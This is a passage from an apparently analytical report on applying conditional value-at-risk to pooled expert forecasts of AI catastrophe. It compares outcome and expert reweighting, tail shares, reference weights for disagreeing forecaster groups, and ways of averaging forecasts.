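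Saturation also makes the value of a measure depend on what else the government does. Suppose each of two measures removes a quarter of the remaining risk and costs 5. At α = 10%, either measure alone lowers the risk to about 11% but raises CVaR to 105, so an agency that considers them one at a time adopts neither. Adopting both lowers the risk to 8.24% and CVaR to about 92.4, so the agency would adopt them if it considered them as a package.

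Researchers have met the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) studied programs that learn from only the worst α share of their attempts. One test was a maze with a short route that a guard sometimes blocks, demanding a payment, and a longer, safe route. With a standard CVaR method, as many as 90% of attempts reached neither the target nor the guard, all with the same low score. When α is 5%, succeeding slightly more often leaves the worst 5% of attempts exactly as bad as before, so the program has nothing to learn from and may never discover the safe route. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if a quarter of the attempts tie for worst and the program makes 400 attempts per step, the chance that it gets anything to learn from within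 a million steps is below one in ten million. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) remarks that people often overlook the problem because they assume that rewards vary continuously.

Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 1 and gradually lower α to the target. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) also describes this remedy. The policy equivalent would be to judge measures by the plain average until the pooled risk is below α, and by CVaR after that. This would work, but policymakers would be using only the average for as long as the risk was high.

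A tie-breaker achieves less because it only applies when strategies have equal CVaR. Rigter shows that several strategies can share the best possible CVaR, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the best expected value among them. A government following this procedure would accept a free cut in the probability of catastrophe from 14.65% to 11%. But if the cut cost 0.01, CVaR would rise from 100 to 100.01, and the government would reject it.

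*Willingness to pay for reductions in health risks when probabilities are distorted* (Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2006) shows that when people replace probabilities with decision weights, the amount they will pay for a small reduction in risk is proportional to the slope of the weighting function. For CVaR, that slope is 1/α while the catastrophe probability is below α and zero once it is above. In the experiments the paper reviews, people respond less to a change in the middle of the range, such as from 55% to 60%, than to one near impossibility or certainty, such as from 0% to 5%, but they do still respond. A decision-maker using CVaR would be indifferent to any change that stays above α. These experiments don't settle how a government should choose, but they offer no support for a weighting function with a flat stretch.

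### Graded severities and larger tail shares

The saturation may come from the assumption that catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Suppose the panel's 14.65% consists of a 4% chance of extinction, with a loss of 100, and a 10.65% chance of a lesser disaster, with a loss of 20. At α = 10%, the tail contains all of the extinction risk and six percentage points of the lesser disaster, so CVaR is (4 × 100 + 6 × 20)/10 = 52. A measure that cuts both risks by a quarter brings the total down to about 11%, as before, but CVaR now falls by 8, to 44, whereas the same cut left it unchanged in the yes-or-no case.

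However, this is entirely due to the reduction in extinction risk. If a measure brings the total down to 11% by reducing only the risk of the lesser disaster, CVaR stays at 52, because that disaster is still likely enough to fill the rest of the tail. At a smaller tail share, reducing extinction risk can also leave CVaR unchanged. Shen and colleagues give 2.5% as the tail share in the Basel guidelines. At that level, extinction fills the whole tail, CVaR is 100, and cutting the chance of extinction from 4% to 3% does not lower it.

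Adding more grades of severity helps only if the worst grade doesn't have a sizeable probability. If losses varied continuously, cutting every probability in the same proportion would always reduce CVaR. Some AI harms could be modelled this way, such as damage in dollars or the number of deaths in a limited disaster. But the size of the population limits the number of deaths, and assigning a single loss to extinction puts all of its probability at the top of the scale. Grading severities therefore moves the saturation to the worst outcome, which is the one many of the experts are arguing about.

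A tail share prevents saturation only if it exceeds the probability of the gravest outcome, which rules out the usual values. Greenberg and colleagues put the common range in their field at 1% to 5%, whereas the mean answer to AI Impacts' latest question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%. If we took that mean as the pooled forecast and gave both outcomes the same loss, every tail share up to 18.3% would treat the catastrophe as certain. For the panel of ten, α must be above 14.65% to avoid saturation and at least 20.9% to keep the effective probability within the range of the forecasts. These limits depend on the forecasts, so a tail share of 25% would suit this panel but would saturate if new evidence raised the pooled forecast to 30%, and only α = 1, the plain average, avoids saturation for every forecast below 100%.

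Independent support for larger tail shares comes from a different problem. In *Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits*, Anderson, Xu and Zhang looked for the option with the smallest worst-case loss when they could only estimate losses from random samples. Their example compared 100 options using 2,000 samples each, repeated 200 times. Minimising CVaR at a tail share of 5% came closer to the right answer than minimising the largest loss in the sample, because the largest loss varied a lot from one sample to the next. So a less extreme measure can lead to better decisions even for someone who cares only about the worst case. But the gain came from averaging out sampling noise, and a pooled forecast of AI catastrophe isn't an estimate from samples.

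### A limit on CVaR is a ceiling on probability

Instead of minimising CVaR, a regulator could set a limit on it and forbid any project that exceeds the limit. Let the limit be τℓ, where ℓ is the loss from the catastrophe and τ is a fraction below 1, and count the cost of precautions separately. The condition is

ℓ × min(1, p̄/α) ≤ τℓ

Since τ is below 1, this holds exactly when p̄ ≤ ατ. With α = 5% and τ = 2%, the pooled probability of catastrophe must be at most 0.1%. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, derives the same result for collisions and concludes that such a limit is just a stricter ceiling on their probability.

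The regulator sets both a tail share and τ, but only their product matters. A tail share of 10% with τ = 1% gives a ceiling of 0.1%, the same as the plain average with τ = 0.1%. Announcing the 0.1% and defending it directly would be clearer.

Engineers have good reasons to limit CVaR when failures come in degrees. In *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization*, Dapogny, Prando and Thibert (2025) limit CVaR instead of the probability that a structure fails, where failure means that some cost exceeds a safety threshold. If a design's CVaR at tail share α is no more than the threshold, its cost exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, because CVaR is never below value-at-risk. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a safe approximation. It is conservative and easier to compute with than the probability itself. *Stochastic Programming with Probability*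 (2007) recommends CVaR for "quantitative" failures, such as the amount of demand that a supplier fails to meet, and probability limits for "qualitative" ones, which either happen or don't. On that advice, a regulator worried about a yes-or-no catastrophe should use a probability limit.

A ceiling doesn't saturate, but progress that falls short of it doesn't count. Cutting the panel's risk from 14.65% to 0.2% would still fail a 0.1% ceiling. One pessimist can also determine the result. With ten equally weighted experts, a single forecast above 1% breaks a 0.1% ceiling, even if the other nine say zero.

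### The defence that CVaR expresses aversion to risk

A defender of outcome reweighting can reply that it is meant to express aversion to risk, not to measure disagreement. A person can be risk-averse even when the probabilities are undisputed. For example, someone who pays more than the expected loss for house insurance can still accept the insurer's fire statistics. On this view, the effective probability is a decision weight, not a belief, so it doesn't matter whether it exceeds every expert's forecast.

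The reply is right about what CVaR is for. Shen and colleagues describe a common approach in which the risk measure captures a person's preferences when they fully trust one model, and a separate step, usually taking the worst case over alternative models, handles doubt about that model. Dapogny and colleagues follow this approach, first defining CVaR for a known distribution. Then, because they don't trust their estimate of the distribution, they take the highest CVaR over a set of distributions close to it. If CVaR already accounted for doubt about the probabilities, they wouldn't need the second step.

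Risk aversion also explains why outcome reweighting recommends the measure costing 36, which all ten experts would reject. When p̄ is below α, CVaR for a single catastrophe is ℓ × p̄/α, which is also the expected loss if the catastrophe has a loss of ℓ/α. At α = 20%, outcome reweighting therefore gives the same advice as the plain average would if the catastrophe had a loss of 500 instead of 100. A government that regards the catastrophe as five times worse than the experts do can accept their probabilities and still overrule their advice. But it then has to justify multiplying the loss by five when the figure of 100 was meant to express how bad the catastrophe is, and the spread of the forecasts is not a reason to do so.

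The defence doesn't help with saturation, which would occur even if everyone knew that the probability was exactly 14.65%. Ordinary risk aversion would hardly make somebody indifferent between a 14.65% and an 11% chance of extinction. The defence also doesn't solve the problem of disputed forecasts, because averaging discards the information about who disagrees with whom before CVaR is applied. A government that wants the disagreement to affect its decision has to keep the experts' forecasts separate.

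## What happens when the experts themselves are reweighted

The second way to apply CVaR, expert reweighting, keeps the forecasts separate and treats the experts as the cases. Expert i has a reference weight wᵢ and, for a catastrophe with loss ℓ, an expected loss of pᵢ × ℓ. The rule looks for new weights λᵢ that make the average of these expected losses as high as the cap on reweighting allows:

result = the maximum of λ₁p₁ℓ + … + λₙpₙℓ over all weights with 0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ wᵢ/α and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

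To find the weights, we rank the experts from the most to the least pessimistic and give each one wᵢ/α until the total reaches 1. With equal reference weights, the result is the average of the most pessimistic α share of the forecasts.

The figures for the panel of ten are again illustrative. At α = 20%, no expert can have a weight above 50%, so the experts who estimate 70% and 35% get half the weight each, and the effective probability is 52.5%. At α = 25%, the limit is 40%, so the same two experts get 40% each, the expert who estimates 20% gets the remaining 20%, and the effective probability is 46%.

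Without the cap, this rule would give all the weight to the expert at 70%, as the highest-forecast rule does. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a paper on managing assets and liabilities, states more generally that when any mixture of the candidate distributions is allowed, the worst mixture always puts all its weight on a single candidate.

This table compares expert reweighting with outcome reweighting, and shows how much a government following each rule should be willing to pay for a measure that halves every expert's forecast:

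| Tail share α | Effective probability, experts reweighted | Effective probability, outcomes reweighted | Most worth paying, experts reweighted | Most worth paying, outcomes reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.65% | 14.65% | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 50% | 28% | 29.3% | 14 | 14.65 |
| 20% | 52.5% | 73.25% | 26.25 | 36.63 |
| 10% | 70% | 100% | 35 | 26.75 |
| 5% | 70% | 100% | 35 | 0 |

### Why expert reweighting never gives the higher figure

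Drawing an expert at random according to the reference weights, and then an outcome from that expert's forecast, gives 20 possible expert-outcome pairs for the panel. The pair "expert at 70%, catastrophe" has a probability of 10% × 70% = 7%, and the pair "expert at 70%, no catastrophe" has 3%. The loss depends only on the outcome, so its overall distribution is the pooled forecast, and the CVaR over the 20 pairs equals the CVaR from outcome reweighting.

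Outcome reweighting can therefore multiply the probability of each pair by its own factor, up to 1/α. Expert reweighting has to multiply the probabilities of both of an expert's pairs by the same factor, λᵢ/wᵢ, which also can't exceed 1/α. Outcome reweighting allows every set of weights that expert reweighting allows, so the maximum under expert reweighting can't be higher than the maximum under outcome reweighting.

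The two rules differ because of the experts outside the tail. At α = 20%, outcome reweighting counts the catastrophes in all ten forecasts. The eight less pessimistic experts contribute 4.15 percentage points of the pooled 14.65%, and dividing 4.15 by 20% gives 20.75 points, the gap between 73.25% and 52.5%. At α = 50%, the experts outside the tail are the five who forecast 3% or less. They contribute only 0.65 points, so the two rules give nearly the same result.

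### Which problems this solves

Reweighting the experts raises the effective probability of catastrophe only when they disagree. If two experts both say 10%, the effective probability is 10% at any tail share α. If one says 0% and the other says 20%, the effective probability is 20% at α = 25%. Reweighting outcomes at the same α gave 40% in both cases.

The result is a weighted average of the forecasts, so it can't exceed the highest one. It also can't fall below the pooled forecast, because the reference weights are always among the permitted ones. If every expert finds that the same option has the lower expected loss, the rule selects that option. A measure that raises the expected loss according to every expert also raises every weighted average of their expected losses, including the highest permitted one. So the rule rejects the measure costing 36, which outcome reweighting recommended,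 at any tail share.

The rule also keeps responding to changes in the forecasts when the risk is high. Halving every forecast leaves the experts in the same order, so the same weights are still the worst and the result halves too. As α falls, the amount worth paying for that halving rises to 35 and stays there. Two measures that each remove a quarter of the risk at a cost of 5 would now both pass at α = 10%, even if an agency considered them one at a time, because the first is worth 17.5 and the second about 13.1.

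Expert reweighting also takes good outcomes into account. Suppose that a precaution gives up a benefit of 10 whenever there is no catastrophe. At α = 10%, outcome reweighting gives this loss no weight, because the tail of the pooled forecast contains only catastrophes. Expert reweighting gives all the weight to the expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 70%. That expert sees a 30% chance of losing the benefit, so the expected loss is 3, compared with about 8.5 under the plain average.

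However, these advantages partly depend on the experts agreeing about what a safety measure does. Suppose the eight less pessimistic experts think that screening orders for synthetic DNA would halve the risk, but the two most pessimistic see no benefit because they expect AI systems to take control without using a pathogen. At α = 20%, the effective probability stays at 52.5%, so the screening is worth nothing. Under the plain average, it would be worth about 2.1 percentage points. Expert reweighting therefore gives weight to reductions in the risk of a likely catastrophe, but overlooks those that only the less pessimistic experts expect.

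Adopting a measure can also change the worst weights. If the expert at 70% thinks a measure would bring the risk down to 7%, and the others think it would halve their own figures, the two highest forecasts become 17.5% and 10%. The effective probability at α = 20% falls to 13.75%. Keeping half the weight on each of the original two pessimists would give 12.25%, which slightly overstates the benefit. An agency therefore can't use one set of pessimistic weights for every policy. It needs each expert's forecast with and without the policy, which surveys of AI risk rarely collect.

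### The effect on a real survey

In the February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety, nine answers were 70% or more. A tail share (α) of 9/59, about 15%, covers exactly those nine, so the effective probability is at least 70%, roughly double the mean of 34.1%. The effective probability can't exceed the highest answer, 95%, which it reaches when α falls to 1/59. Reweighting outcomes instead of experts gives 100% at every tail share up to 34.1%.

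A larger tail share gives a less extreme result. The upper quartile was 50%, so the most pessimistic quarter of respondents must average at least 62%. That is still a very high probability to act on, and the respondents were an unrepresentative group.

The same α can also give different effective probabilities in different panels. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the most pessimistic 5% average at least 70%. To guarantee an effective probability of 70%, the tail share must be as small as 5% among these researchers but can be 15% among the safety leaders. Different questions account for some of the gap, but an agency that announced "we use α = 15%" would tell readers little unless it also said whom it had asked.

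### Experts who are unsure themselves

Expert reweighting treats disagreement between experts as ambiguity and all uncertainty within a forecast as chance, but the boundary between them is partly arbitrary. Suppose an expert says 10% because she thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 19% risk. If she is the only expert on the panel and counts as one case, the effective probability is 10% at every α, but it rises to 19% at α = 50% if her two scenarios count as separate cases with half the weight each.

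Splitting forecasts like this can raise the result but never lower it, because finer cases allow more reweightings. Outcome reweighting never gives a lower figure than expert reweighting for the same reason. If we split every forecast into one scenario in which the catastrophe is certain and another in which it is impossible, the two rules would be identical. They are therefore the ends of a scale, and the position on it depends on how finely somebody describes the experts' uncertainty.

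This is a serious weakness because the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found that roughly half of the variation in its forecasts came from uncertainty that individual experts expressed. An organiser who asks each expert for a range of possible risk levels, and enters each level as a separate case, will get a more pessimistic answer than one who asks experts with the same views for a single number, which hides their uncertainty. Asking every expert in the same way would make the results comparable, but it wouldn't show which way of asking is right.

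### Reweighting outcomes and then experts

Expert reweighting adds no caution when the experts agree. Somebody who is risk-averse even about undisputed probabilities can use a two-layer rule. It first computes the CVaR of the loss under each expert's forecast, with an inner tail share α₁, and then reweights the experts with an outer tail share α₂. For a single catastrophe, expert i's figure is

cᵢ = ℓ × min(1, pᵢ/α₁)

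and the rule takes the highest weighted average of the cᵢ that the outer cap, wᵢ/α₂, allows.

With α₁ = 50%, the panel's forecasts double, except that the highest stops at 100%. They become 0.2%, 0.8%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 100%. With α₂ = 20%, the result is the average of the top two, 85%. This table shows how the choice of each layer affects the effective probability:

| Inside each forecast | Average of experts | Most pessimistic 20% of experts | Most pessimistic expert |
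|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 14.65% | 52.5% | 70% |
| CVaR at α₁ = 50% | 25.3% | 85% | 100% |

Together, the two layers can multiply the probability of an expert–outcome pair by up to 1/α₁ × 1/α₂, which is 10 for the 85% result. A two-layer rule therefore never gives a higher figure than outcome reweighting at the product of the tail shares. Here that product is 10%, which gives an effective probability of 100%. Someone who picks two moderate-looking tail shares can end up with a very pessimistic rule without noticing.

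The inner layer also brings back the problems of outcome reweighting. The result of 85% is higher than any expert's forecast. If a measure cuts every forecast by a quarter, the highest falls from 70% to 52.5%, but it still counts as 100% because it is above α₁. All of the improvement comes from the expert at 35%, whose reweighted figure falls from 70% to 52.5%. The result therefore falls by only about a tenth, to 76.25%. The saturation is milder than before because it affects only experts whose forecasts are above α₁, but the outer layer gives those experts the most weight.

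### Published methods for several candidate distributions

Researchers in finance and operations research have worked on rules like these for at least two decades. Most of this work is about a decision maker who has several candidate probability distributions, or a range of possible values for an unknown parameter, and doesn't know which is right.

The most cautious approach is to compute the CVaR under every candidate and take the highest. *Worst-case conditional value-at-risk with application to robust portfolio management* (2009) shows how to minimise this quantity efficiently for several kinds of uncertainty about the distribution, including when the true distribution is an unknown mixture of given ones. Friedman's *Conditional value-at-risk in the presence of multiple probability measures* describes methods for finding the most dangerous distribution in a collection, and trading strategies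 that optimise under one distribution while keeping CVaR below a limit under several. In the table above, worst-case CVaR is the 100% in the bottom right corner.

Allowing mixtures of the experts' forecasts can raise the highest CVaR, although it can't raise the highest expected loss. Suppose one expert gives a 2% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss, while another is certain of a loss of 40. At α = 5%, both forecasts have a CVaR of 40. Their equal mixture has a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 40, so its CVaR is (1 × 100 + 4 × 40)/5 = 52. This can't happen for a single yes-or-no catastrophe, because a mixture's probability of catastrophe is never above the highest forecast.

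Reweighting the experts has the same form as the "CVaR–Expectation" model in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Qian, Wang and Wen, 2015). The framework applies an inner risk measure to the loss under each possible distribution, then an outer one to the results, weighted by the probability of each distribution. Qian and colleagues show that if both measures are expectations, the result is the expected loss under the averaged distribution. The CVaR–Expectation model uses expectation as the inner measure and CVaR as the outer one. According to Qian and colleagues, nobody had previously applied a risk measure in this way to the expected loss when the distribution was uncertain. They also propose a "CVaR–CVaR" model, which uses CVaR at both layers. In both models, CVaR replaces an outer value-at-risk, mainly because it is easier to compute with.

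Qian and colleagues tested the models on portfolios of four randomly chosen stocks over 300 days in 2010 and 2011. The CVaR–Expectation model had an average daily return of 0.096%, with a standard deviation of 1.34%. A method that guards against the worst distribution in a fixed set had a lower average daily return, 0.088%, but its returns varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.19%. The CVaR–CVaR model had an average daily return of 0.087% and a standard deviation of 1.17%. Qian and colleagues draw no general conclusions about which model is better. Results from daily trading are also weak evidence about a decision that society makes once.

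A related method draws the outer weights from data. Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, start with a posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities a person should assign to each value of an unknown parameter after seeing the data. They compute the expected loss for each value and apply CVaR, or another risk measure, to those expected losses. They present this as a middle ground between ignoring uncertainty about the distribution and considering only the worst case, and expert reweighting has the same appeal.

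Wu and colleagues prove that the extra caution fades as data accumulate. With a large sample and a tail share of 5%, their formula puts CVaR about two standard errors above the true expected loss on average, so four times as much data halves the margin. Surveying 400 experts instead of 100 doesn't shrink the margin, because it measures the spread of opinion more precisely but gives no reason for the spread to narrow. The margin would shrink only if evidence changed the forecasts or the weights.

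*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) extends the two-layer approach to a series of decisions, updating the outer distribution after each observation. In a simulated betting problem, the model gave less variable results than standard risk-averse and worst-case methods, particularly when past data were scarce. Ma and colleagues also mention that in some settings one could apply a single risk measure to the joint distribution of the unknown parameter and the outcome, and the answer may differ depending on a person's attitudes to the two kinds of uncertainty. With experts in place of parameters, the single measure is outcome reweighting, and the difference is that between 73.25% and 52.5%.

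*SENTINEL* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, shows that if the inner and outer risk measures are both coherent, so is their combination. The combined measure therefore keeps the basic properties of a risk measure. For example, adding a fixed loss to every outcome still raises the measured risk by exactly that amount.

In all these methods, the outer layer covers parameters or models. The closest precedent with experts comes from car insurance. Blanco and Pérez-Sánchez (2015), in *On the Aggregation of Experts' Information in Bonus–Malus Systems*, consider an insurer whose experts disagree about how many claims to expect. They compute an expected loss for each expert, sort these losses from largest to smallest and weight them by rank. One of their options adds up the k largest losses. For n equally trusted experts, this sum equals CVaR at α = k/n up to a constant factor.

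Two differences make the precedent weaker than it looks. In the insurance model, "loss" means the squared gap between the premium and the claims, so a premium that is too high is penalised as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If three experts expect 1, 2 and 9 claims and are equally sure of their estimates, minimising the largest loss gives a premium of 5, halfway between the extremes. The rule protects the insurer against large errors in either direction rather than favouring the most pessimistic estimate.

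The other difference is in how the methods use trust in each expert. Blanco and Pérez-Sánchez multiply each expert's loss by a confidence weight before sorting. Applied to catastrophe forecasts, this would rank a 10% forecast from an expert with a weight of 90% as worse than a 50% forecast from an expert with a weight of 10%, because the products are 9% and 5%. Expert reweighting ranks the experts by their forecasts alone and uses the reference weights only to set the caps, so at α = 10% it would use the 50% forecast.

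Conversely, Amarante and Ghossoub (2021) show in *Aggregation of opinions and risk measures* that every coherent risk measure can be read as a generalised average of experts' opinions. However, these "experts" may be mathematical devices rather than people a government could consult.

No published study appears to have applied CVaR to forecasts of AI catastrophe or any other existential risk, so the application described here is built from the general theory. The nearest work on AI is *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a 2026 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It argues that a single probability is a poor way to express uncertainty about AI risk, and proposes two numbers instead. "Belief" is the share of the possibilities that the evidence positively supports, and "plausibility" is the share that the evidence doesn't rule out. If one side of a die is known to show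 a star, two sides are known not to, and the other three are unknown, the belief in a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. CSET shows how to calculate both numbers from expert assessments. The gap between them shows how much is unknown, but the method doesn't include a rule for acting on that uncertainty.

Expert reweighting supplies a rule, but it needs an input that the Bayesian methods get from data. The outer CVaR has the same meaning as in those methods only if each expert's reference weight is the probability that their forecast is the right one to use. Counting every survey answer equally doesn't establish that the weights are those probabilities.

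## Whose forecasts count, how much, and how the weights change with evidence

Before expert reweighting can start, somebody has to choose the reference weights. They matter as much as the tail share α. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned participants ended with a median forecast of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. If we treat each group as one expert and write w for the reference weight of the concerned group, the cap on reweighting lets that weight rise to w/α, but never above 1. Therefore

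effective probability = 0.12% + min(1, w/α) × 19.88%

The formula depends only on the ratio w/α, so halving the concerned group's weight has the same effect as doubling the tail share. The table gives the result for several values of w and α. These figures and the later calculations for the two groups are illustrative, like those for the panel of ten.

| Weight of the concerned group | α = 100% | α = 50% | α = 20% | α = 10% |
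|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

At α = 50%, equal weights give 20%, while a 90/10 split in favour of the sceptics gives 4.1%. The measure from the opening example pays for itself above 4%, so it passes easily with equal weights and only just with the 90/10 split. With equal weights, even the plain average is 10.1%, so no choice of α can lower the result to 4.1%. A government that announced its tail share but not its weights would therefore not have fully disclosed its rule.

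### What the adversarial collaboration found

The equal split came from the design of the study. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain that they wanted two groups of 11 who disagreed strongly. For the sceptics, they chose nine superforecasters and two domain experts whose forecasts of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament had been below 1%. For the concerned group, they looked for people likely to give more than 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They recruited AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

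The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

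The groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to governments or the public responding to the danger rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. At the end, the sceptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%, so the two ranges did not overlap.

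Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and they trusted long theoretical arguments more. Choosing weights for the groups therefore means choosing how far to trust each way of thinking, and eight more weeks of discussion probably wouldn't make that choice easier.

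The weights would matter much less if the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked that question, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. At α = 50%, equal weights give 40% and the 90/10 split gives 32%. Much of the dispute is about when the harm will happen and whether it will extend to extinction.

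### Ways to set the weights

If every person gets the same weight, whoever draws up the invitation list decides how much each group's forecasts count. If the organisers had invited 99 sceptics instead of 11, equal weights per person would have produced the 90/10 split without any new evidence about AI.

Fixing a weight for each group and dividing it among the members avoids this problem, but somebody has to define the groups. Suppose we group the 22 participants by background instead of opinion, and give half the weight to the nine superforecasters and half to the 13 domain experts. Two of the domain experts are sceptics, so the concerned participants together have about 42% of the weight. If we assign each participant their side's median forecast, the effective probability at α = 50% falls from 20% to 16.9%. The weight given to "domain experts" also depends on whether the term means people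 who build AI systems, people who study their dangers, or both.

Another method derives the weights from the forecasts themselves. In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, Carvalho and Larson (2012) imagine experts who repeatedly revise their opinions by averaging everyone's, giving more weight to opinions close to their own. They prove that this process always ends in consensus. In their example, three experts who start at 90%, 5% and 20% converge on about 32%. This is lower than the plain average of 38% because the expert at 90% is far from the other two and so gets less weight.

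This method is a poor way to choose reference weights for a pessimistic rule. On the panel of ten, the experts at 35% and 70% are furthest from the rest, so the method would lower their weights before CVaR raises them. It also assumes that experts who are close to the others are more likely to be right. Real experts don't have to behave like those in the model, as the adversarial collaboration showed.

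### Track records

A better reason to trust one forecaster over another would be a record of accurate forecasts. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included short-range questions partly to build such a record, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

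The experts did better on the AI questions, although both groups underestimated progress. These questions covered scores on three benchmarks and the year an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
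| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal level in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is some reason to give the domain experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to trust them on whether advanced AI would kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero. So the record so far does not support a 90/10 split in either direction. Carvalho and Larson also warn that past success need not predict future success.

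A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration treated the sceptics' refusal to change their minds as evidence too. If an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their predictive record, the commenter reasoned, it is probably too weak to overcome the usual unreliability of long arguments about the future. The commenter also thought that concerned participants had more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Another commenter suggested that people who predict a break with precedent have to argue at length, while sceptics can just point to the precedent. Both comments are fair, but neither specifies numerical weights.

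### Shared sources

Ten experts who have all relied on the same argument provide less evidence than ten who reached their views separately. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration probably had this problem. Many of the concerned participants came through one network of recommendations, and the organisers had asked the sceptics to read the same background material. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that, for each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds. They think this is most likely because people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of important new information. That is sensible, but one person's error can then spread to others.

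The average of n equally accurate forecasters is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. A group of 11 therefore counts as about 1.8 independent forecasters if ρ = 0.5, and as 5.5 if ρ = 0.1. If ρ were 0.5 for the concerned group and 0.1 for the sceptics, weights proportional to these effective sizes would be 25% and 75%, and the effective probability at α = 50% would be 10.1%. With the correlations swapped, it would be 20%. Nobody has measured these correlations for AI catastrophe, and nobody can do so by comparing forecasts with outcomes. A discount for shared sources shouldn't reduce a group's weight below that of one independent expert, because repeating an argument doesn't make it worse.

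### The choice of average

The method of pooling forecasts can also change the result, even before we apply any pessimistic reweighting. So far we have taken the arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. A common alternative is the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. With ten experts, we multiply their odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back into a probability.

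For the panel of ten, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 4.4%, compared with 14.65% for the arithmetic mean. At a tail share of α = 20%, outcome reweighting raises these to effective probabilities of 22% and 73.25%. With the arithmetic mean, it would take a tail share of about 66% to get an effective probability of 22%. For the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, weighted equally, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7% and the arithmetic mean gives 10.1%.

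The geometric mean reduces the influence of the expert at 70%, but it is very sensitive to forecasts near zero. If the most optimistic panel member lowered their forecast from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.4% to 2.3%, while the arithmetic mean would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A single forecast of exactly zero would bring the geometric mean to zero regardless of the other nine.

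The better way to combine forecasts depends on what they represent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers somebody who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert has a 50% chance of having the right probability, the rules of probability require the arithmetic average, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. But the geometric mean has the advantage that if everyone agrees a discovery triples the odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds triple too.

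Expert reweighting needs reference weights that are each expert's probability of being right, which supports using the arithmetic average. But a government that uses the arithmetic average for this reason should be willing to say that the expert who forecasts 70% has a one in ten chance of being right. If it finds that absurd, it should change the weight and explain why, instead of switching to an average that removes the expert's influence.

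The median, a third option, gives 4% for the panel. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts on short-range questions, but it doesn't show which average works best for a rare catastrophe, where the averages differ most.

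### The objection that the forecasts are too unreliable

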